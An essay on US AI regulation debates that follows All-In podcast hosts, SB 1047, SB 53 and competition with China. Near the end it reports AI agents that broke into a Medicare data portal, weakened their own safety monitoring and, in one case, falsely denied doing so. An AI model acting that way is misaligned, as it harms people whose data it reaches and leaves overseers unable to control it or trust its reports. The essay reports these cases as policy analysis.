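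Calacanis then raised regulatory capture, citing Gurley's talk. He said OpenAI had the money to lobby and the startups he invested in did not. Altman replied that he would be fine with a rule covering only models trained on computers that cost more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, which he said would put no burden on startups. Calacanis seemed satisfied and compared the idea to nuclear inspections, which concern only the few who have the raw material for a bomb.

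Altman's figure was far higher than the $100 million in the final version of SB 1047, but the bill's threshold was the cost of the computing used in one training run, while Altman meant the price of the whole cluster. If a $10 billion cluster lasts four years, a three-month run uses up about $600 million of its value, six times the bill's threshold. No developer was known to have a cluster that expensive in May 2024, so Altman's rule would have spared OpenAI too. That is a good answer to the charge that he wanted to burden his competitors, but his rule would also have left every existing model unregulated.

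It also left open who would control the threshold. Altman preferred an agency to a detailed statute because he thought any rules written into law would be wrong within 12 months. An agency that can raise a threshold as technology improves can usually lower it too, which is the kind of expansion Sacks feared from a software commission. SB 1047 was a compromise that would have let regulators change only one of its two thresholds.

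### Friedberg's description of SB 1047

Friedberg told Altman that under the California bill and some federal proposals, the government would audit a company's software and its model's weights, and the company would then "need their check mark in order to deploy it". Altman agreed that there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there", including ones to audit all of a company's source code and examine its model's weights one by one.

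Under the spring 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers would have assessed their own models and certified their compliance to a new state office, but would not have needed its approval before releasing a model. Friedberg's impression is understandable, because even the California Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the office as overseeing "the development of these models". His description was closer to a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023, which called for a licensing body with the power to audit companies.

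The final bill did require yearly audits, but developers would hire private auditors to do them. Friedberg's worry about trade secrets was better founded, because developers had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval*, 2024), and the Attorney General could ask to see it.

Altman suggested aeroplanes as a better model. Regulators test an aeroplane's safety before certifying it, he said, which is "different than reading all of your code". Friedberg replied that this meant reviewing a model's output rather than its insides, and asked how the industry could get the government to do that. He was now open to testing before release, as long as the tests covered what a model did. SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests themselves, so it was closer to what Friedberg wanted than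 he realised. It was also milder than the rules for aeroplanes, since an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator certifies it.

Friedberg also left out the bill's help for smaller developers. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. California had not yet funded the cluster.

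*All-In* seems to have said little directly about SB 1047 between the Altman interview and the veto. The episode a week after the interview, *GPT-4o launches, Glue demo, Ohalo breakthrough, Druck's Argentina bet*, has no chapter on the bill, though Sacks used the episode to demonstrate his new AI product. Two days after the veto, Calacanis discussed the bill at more length on his other podcast, This Week in Startups, in *The AI Supercycle, California's AI Safety Bill Vetoed* (2024). By the time Aaron Levie joined the *All-In* hosts in December, Trump had chosen Sacks as his adviser on AI.

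### Replies from the bill's supporters

Scott Wiener, the bill's author, denied that he had ignored the industry. He told Lawfare that he had been willing to make significant changes, but that some opponents were taking a "get off my lawn" approach and "just don't want any regulation at all of AI".

Friedberg wanted laws against harmful uses of AI, and Palihapitiya wanted a regulator that would have been stricter than SB 1047 for the businesses it covered. Sacks came closest to opposing all AI regulation, but in 2023 he said only that it was too early to regulate.

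Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund who helped shape the bill, gave an explanation that fits Sacks better. In *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that opponents cared less about the details than about making regulation "stop here", because they feared that "if they give an inch", more rules would follow. Sacks had made the same argument about the executive order and thought it was a good reason to concede nothing. Calvin thought refusing was a bad choice because the public would not tolerate it in the long run.

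Wiener also called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This is a good reply to the claim that the bill's demands were outlandish, but a weaker one to Calacanis's concern, because a company with a safety team can comply more cheaply than a newcomer that has just crossed the threshold. That newcomer would still have had to spend over $100 million on a single training run, which few of the startups Calacanis backed could have done.

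A harder objection, which the hosts did not raise with Altman, concerned liability. Developers would have had to guess what a court might later consider reasonable care for a technology with few settled safety practices. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, debated this with Calvin in August 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Friedberg's approach has a similar difficulty, because courts that punish harmful results must still decide how to divide the blame between the person who misused a model and the company that built it.

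SB 1047 lost some support over time. Only one state senator had opposed the early version, but the vote in August was 30 to 9, according to The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024). After the veto, Wiener said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was slightly overstated, because Biden's reporting requirement stayed in force until the following January.

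## Whether regulation would have helped incumbents and China and hurt startups

The hosts' predictions were never properly tested, because Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, SB 1047 never took effect, and Congress did not require licences. The closest tests are two later state laws, both much milder than the licensing the hosts feared.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains a model above it must publish basic safety information on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72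 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, so a licensing requirement could still be ruinous even if SB 53 turns out to be harmless. Eleven months is also too short to judge SB 53's effects.

### Incumbents

Most of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, called it a tough call but thought California should probably pass it.

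This line-up weakens the capture argument but doesn't refute it. Companies rarely lobby against rules that would protect them, but a company can oppose one rule while hoping to help write another. OpenAI told Wiener in an August 2024 letter that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Anthropic fits Sacks's theory better, since it won amendments and then spoke well of the bill. Yet Anthropic was far smaller than Google or Meta, and the bill would have covered it while exempting nearly every smaller company.

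In 2023 Altman had asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency, but he later changed his mind. At a hearing of a different committee, Senate Commerce, on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." In March 2025 OpenAI had also asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

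So OpenAI was seeking favourable federal rules, but lighter ones. That is consistent with George Stigler's theory, which Bill Gurley had drawn on, because an industry that gets the government to leave it alone has also got the policy it wanted. But Sacks had expected OpenAI to seek rules that kept startups out, and a shield from state laws would have helped startups too.

Both camps then spent money on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

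Sacks's accusation became more plausible in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

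Different provisions of such a plan would favour different companies. A compulsory wait would hurt the leader most, because its rivals could catch up in the meantime. The power to block training is more worrying for competition, because a newcomer would need officials' permission to train its first frontier model when Anthropic and OpenAI already had such models.

### Startups

Reaching 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million in computing. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format most developers used. A well-run training job gets about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69.4 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million at $2 an hour.

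By Meta's figures, training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 30.8 million H100-hours, or roughly 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second on each H100. At that speed, training a model to the threshold would cost about $160 million.

The rental price matters more. H100s often cost $4 an hour or more when they were scarce in 2023, which would double the estimate. If the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, a run that just passed the threshold would cost less than $100 million, and SB 1047 would have exempted it. These figures exclude failed runs, experiments and salaries.

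Few developers had reached the threshold by early 2025. The figures below for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3 is based on the model size and amount of training data its developer published.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | One fifth |
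| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Two fifths |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | About 3.3 × 10^24 | One thirtieth |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Several times 10^26 | Above |

Grok 3 is a partial counterexample to the claim that SB 1047's threshold spared startups. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had trained this model, which was large enough for the bill to cover. But xAI had also raised about $12 billion by then. Calacanis's accelerator typically invests around $125,000 in a company, and a single training run at the threshold would cost more than a thousand times that.

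The $500 million revenue threshold in the later state laws helps a newcomer like xAI more than a dorm-room founder, who was exempt anyway. A laboratory that had raised billions but had no revenue would have faced all of SB 1047's duties, but is subject only to the lighter duties in SB 53.

Regulation could still have hurt startups indirectly, because most of them rent access to a large model or download an open one. For those that rent, the cost of an audit at OpenAI would barely raise the price they pay. Delays in releasing new models would matter more, since a startup whose product needs a new model would have to wait for its review.

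Startups that rely on open models had more to fear, because a developer facing liability for what strangers did with its model might stop publishing it. Europe offers a partial precedent. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from companies based in the European Union, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Much of that dispute was about privacy law and training data, but Meta's decision still left European startups without a free model that their American competitors could use.

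Meta also grew more cautious about releasing open models, although no American law restricted them at the time. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A startup that depends on someone else's free model can lose it if the owner's plans change, and SB 1047 would have given owners one more reason to withdraw their models.

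### China

The best open models are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American systems. On the October 2025 episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, Palihapitiya said he had moved much of his company's work to Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because it performed better and cost far less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He was running it on Groq, in which he had invested.

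In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead over China in AI at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Delays do matter when the lead is that short. A 90-day review of every new model would use up a third to a half of it if American developers stopped work while they waited, though in practice they could keep training the next model.

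But China caught up while American developers were almost unregulated, so its progress shows that it is a real competitor but not how much a law like SB 1047 would have helped it.

China's main handicap is computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

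The American government helped cause that shortage. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so at least one kind of AI regulation has held China back. In office, Sacks defended selling some less powerful Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, arguing that it would keep them dependent on American technology. Critics of this looser rule warned that it would help China, because chips were what its laboratories lacked most.

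China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. That is much closer to licensing than anything in Biden's order. DeepSeek and Alibaba built strong models under these rules, so strict regulation can evidently coexist with fast progress, though it is unclear whether China would have moved faster without it. The comparison has limits, because Chinese officials check mainly for forbidden political content, and the rules exempt models that companies do not offer to the public. In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

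Friedberg made a newer version of the argument on the show in August 2026. He said that once laboratories achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, they could move to any country with light rules, needing only chips, power and an internet connection (Shortform (2026)). This understates the difficulty, because advanced chips are scarce and the American government controls their export.

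### Three years later

Friedberg had given the order's standards three years to become obsolete. The time ran out in November 2026, and he was about half right.

SB 53 kept the compute threshold, which still identifies the companies with the largest training runs but has become a worse guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a thirtieth of the threshold amount. In January 2025 DeepSeek turned it into R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Such models gain much of their ability from further training after the main run and from extra computing when someone uses them, which does not count towards a training threshold.

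Dean Ball, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, supported SB 53 in 2025 because the abilities of reasoning models had impressed him, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Ball still thinks compute thresholds are the wrong tool and would regulate companies instead of models. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is a step in that direction. The bill also requires California's technology department to review the bill's definitions every year, although only the legislature can change them.

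Sacks's claim that it was too early to regulate is harder to judge. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

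Palihapitiya, who had feared such attacks in 2023, was right about the general trend. But the centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of old ones, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all it had seen. That supports Friedberg's doubt that controlling models would stop criminals. SB 1047 would have done little about a cheap open model trained below the bill's threshold, especially one from abroad.

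Self-regulation did worse in 2026. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October. In June, one of the agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

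OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases, but a company that chooses when to disclose can take three months. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, but only if an incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, so a breach with minor effects might not have qualified.

Another case comes closer to what SB 53 covers. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one had then falsely denied doing so. SB 53 requires a developer to report when a model, outside a test, deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the increase is material.

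The Medicare breach also exposes a gap in outcome-based regulation. The hacking laws that Friedberg relied on generally punish people who meant to break in. When an AI agent breaks in without being told to, there may be no one to punish under those laws, though a victim could still sue the developer for negligence.

Self-regulation did not keep heavier rules away as Calacanis had hoped. The Australian government decided to create a regulator and make companies report AI breaches, according to a Reuters headline in the show notes for Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down*.

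### The hosts after 2024

As Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, Sacks was able to act on his arguments. He helped build a policy of removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat, according to Basu (2026) in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. State laws were a particular target. In October 2025 Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

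The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence on government, accuses Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to benefit industry while holding extensive AI and crypto investments. The conflict of interest it describes was serious enough for the White House to issue Sacks ethics waivers. Sacks held his views before he took the job, but he also already had investments that stood to gain from them.

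Sacks left the White House post in 2026 but still advises Trump from outside. He now co-chairs the president's science council, whose first members Trump appointed in March (The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026)). Friedberg is also a member.

Trump came closest to Palihapitiya's idea of an FDA for AI in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House. Officials considered a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Basu reports that Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and could let China catch up, and that Trump weakened the plan. The argument about China helped persuade him, and industry leaders successfully lobbied against a rule that Sacks had once expected them to want.

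In August 2026 Sacks mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. The investor Gavin Baker had said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker's account was hearsay, and Amodei responded to it publicly.

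On the next episode, the hosts discussed self-regulatory organisations, according to All-In's notes. In finance, such bodies write and enforce rules for their members under a government agency's supervision. The idea falls between Calacanis's film ratings and Palihapitiya's regulator. One weakness, which Shortform records from the discussion, is that the biggest closed-model companies could shape the standards and capture the process.

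Of the hosts, Palihapitiya seems to have changed his position the most. He had wanted an FDA for AI, but in August 2026 he was questioning the "AI doom narrative", though he could doubt that AI will destroy humanity and still want some products tested. By September he was among the people mentioned for a new post of White House AI czar, but Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026)).

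Calacanis often criticises Trump on other subjects, but Basu found that he largely agreed with his co-hosts about how revolutionary AI is. That September the hosts spent much of an episode portraying the alarm over a former Anthropic researcher's safety warnings as an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later Trump phoned in to their conference and called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax".

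Sacks has changed his position the least. In 2023 he wanted to see how people misused AI before anyone regulated it. In September 2026, when there were many examples of misuse, he told CBS News that safety was up to developers and that "this is becoming a panic". He has never said what evidence would show that it was time to regulate.
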